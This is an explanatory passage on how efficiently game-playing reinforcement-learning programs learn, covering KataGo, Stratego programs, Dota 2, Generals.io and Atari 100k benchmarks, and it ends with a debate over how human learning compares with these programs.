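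To find out which changes mattered, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out a different component each time. The last column of the next table shows how much faster the complete program reached each run's final strength. For example, it was 1.6 times as fast as the run without global pooling.

| Component left out | Elo lost | Speed-up from the component |
|---|---|---|
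| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 161 | 1.55 |

Playout cap randomization varies the number of simulations, or playouts, per move because the policy and the value network have conflicting needs. The value network gets one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy needs long searches, because short ones hardly improve on its own predictions. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, eventually with 1,000 and 200 simulations respectively. It recorded only the positions with a full search for training. With 200,000 simulations, a program that always ran full searches could play one game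 of 200 moves, which would supply one result and 200 policy targets. KataGo's mixture averages 400 simulations per move, so the same total would supply 2.5 game results and 125 policy targets.

Random noise can lead the search to try a good move, but the search may abandon it if it looks bad at first. KataGo uses forced playouts to reduce this risk. Each move already tried gets a minimum of √(2PN) simulations, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of simulations. For a move with a probability of 1% in a search of 1,000 simulations, the minimum is between four and five. Most of these moves are bad, and the ordinary training target would teach the network to play them occasionally, so KataGo subtracts the extra simulations from the target unless the move turned out to be good.

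Global pooling changes the network itself by calculating averages and maximum values over the whole board and making them available at every point. Without it, a convolutional network, the type that AlphaZero and KataGo use, combines information from small neighbourhoods, so information from one side of the board takes many layers to reach the other. Global pooling helps in Go because a fight in one corner can depend on a threat in another. The improvement was small at first and grew during training.

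The remaining components give the network more to learn from, or tell it more about each position. KataGo predicts the opponent's next move as well as its own, although it never uses the opponent's predicted move to choose where to play. It also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership labels show which area the network got wrong. A finished game on a standard board has 361 ownership labels and only one result. Wu suggests that predicting the parts of an outcome will help wherever the outcome depends on separate smaller events.

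KataGo's inputs also include some facts that AlphaZero had to discover, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether a common capturing sequence will work. A few rules discourage pointless moves at the end of a game. These additions make KataGo a less pure test of self-play, but a factor of 1.55 is only a small part of the total speed-up.

The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9.1. The four that don't depend on Go contribute a factor of about 3.6, and the other two a factor of about 2.6. Wu thinks the true total is higher, since some components were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering. KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones as training progressed, which Wu didn't test separately. By his measure, one evaluation by the smallest network takes about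 a twenty-fourth of the computation of one by the largest.

The fiftyfold saving in computation doesn't imply a similar saving in games. KataGo's 4.2 million games are close to the 4.9 million of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations for every move, four times KataGo's later average, and its network stayed the same size throughout. KataGo mostly used less computation per game and got more information from each one.

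The method continued to improve between KataGo's runs. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, said that the second run, which lasted 19 days, passed the earlier one-week run in just over three days on slightly less hardware. Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 called KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program, put the training of its later networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the 19-day run. That total is about 29 times what KataGo needed to overtake ELF, and the program was already superhuman before then.

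### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Other developers used volunteers' computers to repeat DeepMind's work. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program started by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, followed AlphaGo Zero's method over several years. Its last networks were much stronger than ELF. Wu estimated that KataGo reached the same level with about a tenth as much self-play computation, and he considered this comparison favourable to Leela Zero, whose final network was twice as deep as KataGo's.

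It is hard to say how much data Leela Zero needed. Software errors slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of its training, and some of the game records are no longer public. Stronger networks from ELF also generated part of the data, which probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have from its own games. Counting only Leela Zero's games against itself would therefore be misleading.

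Leela Chess Zero applied the same approach to chess. Its newer networks are transformers instead of convolutional networks, and Lin and colleagues, citing earlier work, say they play at grandmaster level without search. With search, the program was once about as strong as Stockfish in computer championships, but Stockfish has since overtaken it. Self-play was enough for superhuman chess, but Stockfish, the strongest engine, combines classical search with a neural network.

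DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but the independent developers behind these projects reached superhuman strength in Go with different code and much less hardware, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to DeepMind's system. Silver and colleagues also found that separate training runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength.

### What self-play requires

AlphaZero learned without human games, but its developers gave it the exact rules. The program uses them to exclude illegal moves and, during its search, to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a learned model instead of the rules, but it still needs a real game or simulator to generate its training data.

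The simulator has to be fast because the program needs so many games. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second. Two people playing hour-long games without breaks would need about 5,000 years to play that many. A robot handling real objects might take a minute per attempt, so a single robot would need eight years to make even 4.2 million attempts, the number of games KataGo played. Using many robots would shorten the wait but not reduce the total amount of work.

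The result must also be clear. At the end of a board game, the program can compute z from the rules quickly and without error. KataGo plays its training games to the end, even when one side is clearly losing, partly because the final board supplies the ownership labels. In a task without such rules, a person or a learned scoring system would have to judge each attempt. People would be slow, and a program trained against a learned scoring system may find ways to score well without doing the task well.

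A program also learns most from opponents close to its own strength. If it wins half its games, each result carries one bit of information, the maximum for a win or loss. If it wins 99%, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A beginner that played only against Stockfish would lose every game, so z, the game result, would be −1 for good and bad moves alike. Self-play solves this problem because the opponent improves with the learner. When KataGo starts training games from deliberately unusual openings, it adjusts the points that one side receives as compensation to give both sides a fair chance.

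A program that plays only itself is not trained on positions that its own style doesn't produce. To vary KataGo's training games, Wu randomized the board size and rules, gave one side extra moves in about 5% of games, and occasionally made the program try a move it would normally reject. These measures still left weaknesses, since Wang and colleagues later trained an adversary that beat KataGo.

In Go, chess and shogi, both players also see the whole position. The search can therefore start from the actual state of the game and treat the opponent as having the same information.

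## Self-play with hidden information: poker, Stratego and real-time strategy

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and the value of a bet depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. Suppose the pot holds one chip and Alice has an equal chance of a winning or a losing hand. She may bet one more chip, and Bob, who can't tell which hand she has, must call or fold. If Alice bets only with winning hands, Bob should fold every time, and she earns an average of 0.5 chips. If she also bets with every losing hand, Bob should always call, and her average is again 0.5. Her best plan is to bet with all her winning hands and half her losing ones, which earns an average of 0.75 chips whatever Bob does.

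AlphaZero's method doesn't account for hidden information. Its search starts from the actual position, which a poker player doesn't know, and it values each position without considering what the player would have done with other cards. Good poker also requires the right mixture of moves, and self-play can keep missing it. If Alice never bluffs, Bob learns to fold when she bets, so she does better by bluffing. Once she bluffs all the time, Bob learns to call, and she does better by going back to not bluffing.

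### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a program starts with the exploitable mixture described earlier, half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors. When it plays a copy of itself, paper earns the most, so training makes paper more common. Once paper is common enough, scissors becomes the best reply, and later rock does. Each version can beat the one before it without being any harder to exploit.

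One remedy is to pull the program towards a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, use an update of this kind, in which each move's new probability is proportional to

[exp(q) × ρ^α × π^β]^(1/(α+β))

Here q is the move's average payoff, π is its current probability and ρ is its probability under the reference policy. A larger β makes the update smaller. The parameter α sets the strength of the pull, which researchers call regularisation. The table applies the formula to the example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that plays each option a third of the time.

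| Updates | Rock / paper / scissors, no pull (α = 0) | Rock / paper / scissors, with pull (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 25% / 25% |
| 4 | 21% / 61% / 18% | 31% / 39% / 30% |
| 9 | 14% / 10% / 76% | 33% / 32% / 35% |
| 13 | 81% / 4% / 15% | 34% / 33% / 33% |

Without the pull, the program returns to rock after 13 updates and is further from the equilibrium than when it started. The pull makes it settle on playing each move a third of the time. The strength of the pull has to match the size of the updates. With α = 0.1, the program would never settle at the current update size, but it would if β were 10, which makes each update about a tenth as large.

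The reference policy in this example is random play, which happens to be the equilibrium. In most games random play is poor, so a permanent pull towards it would keep the program weak. The method therefore has to weaken the pull during training or change the reference policy.

### Averages and past opponents

Poker programs dealt with cycling differently, by averaging their strategies over many rounds of play. Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and Pluribus, which played against several opponents at once, both built on counterfactual regret minimisation. After each round of simulated play, this method calculates the regret for each alternative action, meaning how much better it would have done, and then favours the actions with the most accumulated regret. The current strategy may keep cycling, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the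 other's loss, the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues explain that the most successful methods for such games reformulate the game around the information that all players share. The computation this requires grows with the number of hidden possibilities. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

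Developers of programs for large video games trained them against past versions of themselves as well as the current one. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that had switched to scissors would still lose to old copies that played rock, so it would have to remember how to beat them.

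The length of the game was another difficulty. OpenAI Five takes some 20,000 steps in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with some 200 moves in a game of Go. The developers therefore used reward shaping, which meant adding rewards for events during the game, such as collecting resources. They subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. Berner and colleagues report that the added rewards were important for successful training.

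OpenAI Five trained for 180 days over ten months, on a batch of about two million steps every two seconds. At that rate it would have processed around 16 trillion steps, equivalent to hundreds of millions of full games or tens of thousands of years of play. This estimate is rough because the batches varied from one to three million steps and the program may have trained on some steps more than once. The developers changed the network or the game more than twenty times during training, and carried over the learned parameters each time because starting again would have cost too much. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in a restricted version of Dota 2.

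OpenAI Five used no human games, although people designed its rewards and scripted some of its decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy items. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human replays and then trained in a league of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) lists the league's members as main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents aim to play well against everyone, while the exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. A league makes agents less likely to cycle through strategies that beat one another, but the developers have to train several kinds of agent and decide which ones play each other.

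### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are, so a player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. When one piece moves onto an opposing piece, both players learn the two ranks, and usually the weaker piece leaves the board.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego entirely through self-play, without human games or search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided search because the hidden pieces could be arranged in too many ways to consider. They changed the reward to stop training from cycling between strategies. A player loses some reward for choosing an action more often than a reference policy does, and gains some when the opponent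 does so. With this change, training settles at a fixed point, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The example starts from a reference policy that chooses heads 99.9% of the time. The first round reaches a fixed point where one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. These policies become the next reference, and the later fixed points approach the equilibrium. The method provably converges for a small game like this one, but in Stratego a neural network only approximates each fixed point, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

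DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and placed third there, but it fell short of the best players. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced. Four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer was among the players who beat it.

### Ataraxos

Niemeijer later played 20 games against Ataraxos, a program that Sokota and colleagues built and described in *Nature* in 2026. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Like DeepNash, it learned without human games, but it used much less data.

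| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100 GPUs |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The cost of Ataraxos includes another four days on four GPUs for its belief network, described below. Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos needed roughly 30 times fewer games than DeepNash, 100 times fewer training examples and 500 times less spending on computing. The spending figure is the least certain, because DeepNash's training time comes from one researcher's recollection. Part of the lower cost came from a simulator that runs on the GPU and is designed for about 10 million moves per second, but the simulator's speed can't explain why Ataraxos needed fewer games.

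Ataraxos still played about 40 times as many games as KataGo did in its 19-day run in Go, but the two programs used a broadly similar number of network evaluations to choose their training moves. Ataraxos doesn't search during training, so each of its 208 billion steps took a single evaluation. KataGo ran several hundred simulations per move, which comes to a few hundred billion over its 4.2 million games. The two programs used different networks and GPUs, however.

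Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Games start from the first network's arrangements, and the results train both networks together.

To prevent cycling, Sokota and colleagues pull the move network towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The pull is strong and the updates are large early in training, and both then shrink, as the rock-paper-scissors example suggests they should. Over about 42,000 rounds, the coefficient for the pull falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the learning rate, which limits the size of each update, falls to a twentieth of its initial value. The program remained weak when the pull faded too slowly. When it faded too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost most of its randomness. After that, it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

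The move network also trains on only some of its moves. Ataraxos estimates each move's advantage, which is how much better or worse the game went after the move than the value network had predicted. It keeps only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Most of the others contain little to learn from, for example because one side had already won. Filtering made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. It also made the program learn more from each simulated step and end up stronger, which Sokota and colleagues didn't expect and can't yet explain.

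### Search with hidden pieces

During a match, Ataraxos searches before each move. It first predicts the opponent's hidden pieces with a belief network, which was trained on games between copies of the finished program. The network predicts the pieces one after another, taking its earlier predictions into account. The correct answers for training come from the simulator, which has the identity of every piece.

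In a position with 20 legal moves, Ataraxos would draw about 50 possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and try each move with each arrangement, for 1,000 continuations. The move network plays both sides until 40 moves have passed, and the program averages the value estimates at the end to get q for each legal move. It then applies the update formula from the rock-paper-scissors example once, to the current position only, and draws its move from the resulting probabilities. In the formula, π is the move network's own probability, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02.

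With these settings, if one move's estimated value is 0.02 higher than another's on a scale from −1 to 1, the search multiplies its probability relative to the other move by about 2.5. Without the term for the network's own probability (β = 0), the factor would be about 22,000, and the program would nearly always play the move with the higher estimate, even when the difference was this small. The table gives the strength of several versions.

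| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 2169 |
| Belief network replaced by beliefs that assume random play | 2148 |
| No pull towards random play (α = 0) | 2174 |
| No pull towards the move network (β = 0) | 1733 |

Full search adds 123 points, or an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. The belief network accounts for perhaps 70 of these points, but each rating with search is uncertain by about 40 points, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The search in the last row, which relies entirely on the continuations, clearly plays far worse than the network alone. All the continuations assume that both players move like Ataraxos, so this search finds moves that work only against Ataraxos.

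The training experiments are harder to interpret. Removing the filtering, the falling learning rate or the falling pull made a clear difference. When the pieces started in random positions instead of learned ones, the program improved much less, partly because its assumptions about opponents' arrangements were false. But Sokota and colleagues didn't adjust the other settings after removing a component, so the results apply only to the finished design and don't show which component explains the thirtyfold saving over DeepNash, which also uses a different kind of network.

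### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues applied the same method to three other games. One of them, Barrage Stratego, has 8 pieces per side, so games are shorter and depend more on risk and bluffing. The network trained for 12 days on four GPUs. Without search, it won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players: 29–17 with 4 draws, 36–12 with 2 draws, and 26–21 with 3 draws against Niemeijer. With search, it beat Niemeijer again, 31–14 with 5 draws, although he already knew its style.

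Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Playing only with copies of itself, Ataraxos averaged 24.4 to 24.9 out of a maximum of 25, depending on the number of players, and set new records among programs. Search helped most in the five-player game, where it raised the share of perfect scores from 27% to 58%. The two-player version needed about a hundredth as much computation as the previous record holder. These scores measure how well the program cooperates with itself, and a team that included people might do worse.

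In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, one player competes against two others who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. A program trained for two days on four GPUs, with eight hours of training for its belief network, beat the two strongest earlier programs, PerfectDou and DouZero. Neither the Hanabi nor the dou dizhu result involved human opponents, so they support calling these programs the best available, but not superhuman.

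### Generals.io

Straka and colleagues used Generals.io to test whether an AI system needs leagues, shaped rewards or human data to learn a real-time strategy game. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players gather armies, spread across the map and try to capture the opponent's general, but see only the cells next to their own territory. Both players move every half second.

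*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) also describes a weaker agent that Straka had already built using all these aids. He filtered 347,000 human replays down to 16,320 games between active players, with at least one strong player in each, for a total of about 9 million moves. An agent trained to imitate these moves ranked among the top 150 players. Self-play took it into the top 100, but it always settled on an aggressive style that good defenders could beat. After he added shaped rewards and a pool of three opponents, it reached the top 25. The whole process used about 143 million samples.

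The new agent started from random parameters and trained for seven days on four GPUs. It played only against the current version of itself, and its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The settings that Straka and colleagues give imply that the version they entered in ranked games had trained on about 40 billion frames (a frame is one turn of one game). Each frame gives one sample per player, for a total of about 80 billion samples. The agent kept a quarter of them, using the same kind of filtering as Ataraxos.

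Generating this much data was practical because the new simulator ran at up to 42.8 million frames per second on one GPU, compared with about 3,500 for the old one. At its top speed, the new simulator would take about 15 minutes to produce 40 billion frames. Running and training the network took up the rest of the week.

The agent had no human games to learn from, so its first wins had to come by chance. On a full-sized map the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures one. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in four stages, to between 17 and 28 steps, without changing the reward. The agent moved on to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

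The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months of public play. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. By the time Straka wrote his account, it had fallen to second place, and other developers were building on his code.

For ranked play, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, as Sokota and colleagues had done in Stratego. At the end of training, the averaged network was 32 Elo points stronger than the latest one. They suggest that averaging preserves responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets in self-play, as a pool of past opponents would.

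They also repeated the filtering experiment. After 24 hours, agents that trained on only some of their moves were 150 to 250 points ahead of those that trained on all of them. But the two groups learned about equally fast per frame. In Generals.io, filtering mainly saved computation, whereas in Stratego it had also reduced the amount of play needed.

Straka and colleagues measured the effect of reward shaping by training four pairs of smaller agents. One agent in each pair received the plain reward, and the other also received a reward for gaining land and armies relative to the opponent. The extra rewards give the agent earlier feedback on whether it is doing well. They don't change which strategy is best, because they add up to the same total whatever the agent does after the start.

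After about 1.3 billion frames, the agents with the shaped reward were ahead by an average of 150 Elo points. After 2.6 billion, their average lead had fallen to about 90 points, but it varied widely between the four pairs. It had disappeared in two of them and was still 152 and 219 points in the others. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average lead would shrink further with the final agent's 40 billion frames, but they didn't train a shaped agent for that long.

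## Learning a game from little play: Atari programs and people

Straka and colleagues could train on tens of billions of frames because they had a very fast simulator. When each step of play is slow or expensive, a program has to learn more from each one. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The games differ greatly, and each keeps a score that can serve as the reward.

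DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015, learned these games from the screen images and the score. It trained on each game separately for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at 60 frames per second. Because it chose a new action only every fourth frame, this was 50 million environment steps. Atari 100k, a benchmark from 2020, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is 1/500 of what DQN used. At the same speed, that is an hour and 51 minutes of play, which researchers usually round to two hours.

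### The human-normalised score

Raw scores aren't comparable between games, since 15 points is a good result in Pong and a terrible one in Crazy Climber. Researchers therefore convert them:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. A program that scores 400.1 therefore has a normalised score of (400.1 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or 13.8.

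The human in this formula is a professional games tester, according to *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's post about DQN. The tester had about two hours of practice at each game and was not a record holder. A perfect game of Breakout scores 864 points. If 864 replaces the tester's 30.5 in the formula, the normalised score of a program with 400 points falls from 13.8 to 0.46. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) treats a score above 1 as superhuman only when the reference is the best human score. Several papers on Atari 100k use "superhuman" for the much weaker claim that a program beat the tester.

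A few games in which programs do extremely well can dominate the mean over the 26 games. The median, which is the middle result, and the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the results, are less affected by such games.

### Training repeatedly on stored experience

DQN learns an action-value Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the player takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. After an action that earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training moves the estimate towards

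r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. Suppose γ is 0.99, the action earned one point, and the network values the best next action at 5. The target is then 5.95, and if the previous estimate was 5, it rises a little.

This calculation uses only the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The program can store these and train on them again much later, even if it would now choose a different action. Google Research reports that DQN's performance fell severely when DeepMind's researchers switched off this reuse, called experience replay.

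The replay ratio is the number of parameter updates per environment step. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) gives it as 0.25 for DQN, while BBF, a program from 2023, performs best at 8. If each update uses 32 stored steps, DQN trains on each step about 8 times and BBF about 256 times.

More repetition can also do harm, because the targets include the network's own estimates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how an error can reinforce itself in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. When an action earns a point, the network raises its estimate of that action's value. It also raises its estimate for the same action in the next situation, because the two screens look alike. That action may now seem the best choice in the next situation, which raises the target,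 and the higher target raises the first estimate again. If training kept repeating this one step, the estimate would approach r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a single point could grow into a value of 100.

Chen and colleagues also found that at higher replay ratios a few parameters became much larger than the rest, a pattern they link to networks losing their ability to learn from new experience. The best ratio depended on the game. Performance in Bank Heist kept improving up to a ratio of 8, while moderate ratios such as 4 helped in Alien and Amidar, and lower ones worked best in Breakout.

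*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, which periodically resets some of its network's layers so that early experience has less lasting influence. Its training also discourages large parameters. The network learns to predict its own internal description of later screens, so it can learn from steps where the score doesn't change.

BBF's network is larger than those of earlier programs of this type, but size alone doesn't explain its success. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened it from 39 million parameters to about 210 million, the IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. When they instead trained five networks of the original size and averaged their value estimates, which cancels some of the noise, the IQM rose to 0.96. The five networks took about eight times as much computation as one. All three results used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation, so they understate what BBF can do.

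### Planning and practising in a learned model

MuZero's search uses a learned model to predict the results of actions. EfficientZero (2021) adapted MuZero to small amounts of play. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *EfficientZero V2*, it has four learned parts:

| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| s = H(o) | an internal state s from the screen images o |
| (s′, r) = G(s, a) | the next state and the reward after action a |
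| p = P(s) | the probability of each action |
| v = V(s) | the expected future reward |

To plan, the program applies H to the current screen and then applies G repeatedly to follow different sequences of actions. It doesn't have to draw the future screens. As in AlphaZero, the action probabilities and values from the search become training targets for P and V.

The hard part is learning G, which predicts the next state, from two hours of play. Most steps in many Atari games earn no points, so the rewards alone contain little information about how the game works. EfficientZero therefore trains G to bring each predicted state closer to the state that H computes from the real next screen, which gives G a detailed target at every step. With this and other changes, EfficientZero reached a mean normalised score of 1.95 on Atari 100k, compared with 0.56 for MuZero.

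EfficientZero V2 also learns more from old experience. Suppose the program lost a life soon after reaching a situation in one of its first games. The recorded rewards reflect its weaker early play, so they would make the situation look worse than it is for the improved program. V2 instead searches again from the stored situation, using its latest model and policy, and averages the resulting value estimates. Because this works badly while the model is inaccurate, V2 uses the recorded rewards early in training, and it continues to use them for its most recent experience.

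Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses the model for practice. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, so one real step can produce many imagined ones. But errors accumulate. If each imagined step had an independent 98% chance of being right, all 15 would be right only 74% of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that 15 steps may be too many.

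Collecting diamonds in the game Minecraft takes thousands of decisions with few rewards. DreamerV3 was the first program to do it without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks. Dreamer 4 (2025) also collected diamonds, and did not play the real game during training, according to a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. Instead, it built a model of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside that model. It needed the players' keyboard and mouse inputs for just 100 of those hours to learn most of what it learned about the effects of actions.

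### Scores after two hours

The next table compares the main results on Atari 100k. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduced TWISTER, which, like Dreamer, trains inside a learned model of the game.

| Program | Method | Mean | Median | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | model and search | 0.56 | 0.23 | 5 of 26 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | model and search | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 |
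| DreamerV3 (2023) | model and practice | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 |
| BBF (2023) | stored experience | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | model and search | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
| TWISTER (2025) | model and practice | 1.62 | 0.77 | not given |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | stored experience | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

In 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 the best program on the benchmark, and the later results here don't clearly surpass it. TWISTER's claimed record covers only programs that learn a model but don't search. *Simulus* (2025), another program of this kind, reached a slightly higher mean of 1.645. Chen and colleagues reported the highest median and IQM in their comparison but left out both versions of EfficientZero. Their IQM of 1.070 was also barely above the 1.045 they listed for BBF.

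The published averages for EfficientZero V2 don't quite match its scores in the individual games. Applying the formula to those scores gives a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, which would still be the highest in the table.

Results vary enormously between games, which the average doesn't show. EfficientZero V2 scored 61,810 in Asterix, compared with the tester's 8,503, but only about 100 in Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571. The tester beat every program in Wang, Liu and colleagues' comparison in nine of the 26 games. As the LessWrong essay points out, these games mostly require long exploration, patient timing, or many correct actions before a reward. Programs do best in fast games with frequent points. The benchmark already favours programs because its designers chose games that don't need advanced exploration or memory.

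Programs can do better with far more play. Agent57, a DeepMind program whose training also rewards it for finding something new, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a larger Atari set. But it needed the equivalent of decades of play, while people have set Atari records after a few years or even months, according to *GDI* (2021).

### What people know before they start

Unlike a program, a person starts two hours of practice having already seen ladders, keys and falling objects. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by changing a platform game's appearance while keeping its structure. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces and ladders the player could use, made objects with the same function look different, or turned the game on its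 side so that gravity pulled sideways.

Several of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, players took over 20 minutes to complete the game, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising what worked. A reinforcement-learning program that sought out new situations played a smaller, related game. Removing the meaning of objects hardly affected it, presumably because it had never used that meaning, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

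A tenfold difference for the same kind of learner is strong evidence that much of people's speed comes from what they already know. The difference doesn't measure all of that knowledge, because even in the hardest version people could still navigate, control their hands and expect objects to persist. It also doesn't separate what people learn in childhood from what evolution supplied.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) instead gave a program some of this knowledge. The program modeled each game in terms of objects, physical rules, other agents and goals, and had to work out which rules applied. In the Atari-style games tested, it learned nearly as quickly as people did.

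This result shows that suitable concepts can be enough for fast learning in such games. But the researchers supplied the concepts, and the program was not a deep neural network, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion objected. The result therefore doesn't establish whether a network could acquire similar concepts from experience, or how much experience it would need.

### The dispute over the comparison with people

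The LessWrong essay argues that most of the apparent gap between people and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager may learn to drive in about 30 hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. A network that starts from random parameters has to acquire the equivalent of that experience while it learns the task. Evolution also gives children drives such as curiosity, which affect what they pay attention to.

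Similarly, a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens. But the child has also been seeing, and the essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second. Over 200 million waking seconds, this comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits, about 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is very rough, and much of what the eyes send repeats from one moment to the next.

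The essay also cites network size as a reason for the gap. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same accuracy. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, which nobody has established, even the largest current networks are small by comparison. On this view, known methods such as learned models, replay and larger networks can close most of the remaining gap, but they usually save data by using more computation.

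Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, disagreed in his comments on the essay. He accepted that it's unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's entire data, but argued that the gap would remain if the data were equal. He said no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive after 30 hours in a car. If one existed, he argued, companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what they did.

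The essay's author replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 would have a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Such a network would be too large for a car's computer, which could be one reason nobody has built it. But two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, and the 60% figure is a guess about an experiment no one has run. The author also agreed that some ideas for humanlike learning are still missing.

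Byrnes also doubts that the amount of sensory data explains human learning, since people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as others except where the missing sense matters directly. This is a good reason to give the factor of 15 little weight. It does little to weaken the argument about prior knowledge, because people also learn about objects and goals through touch, movement and conversation.

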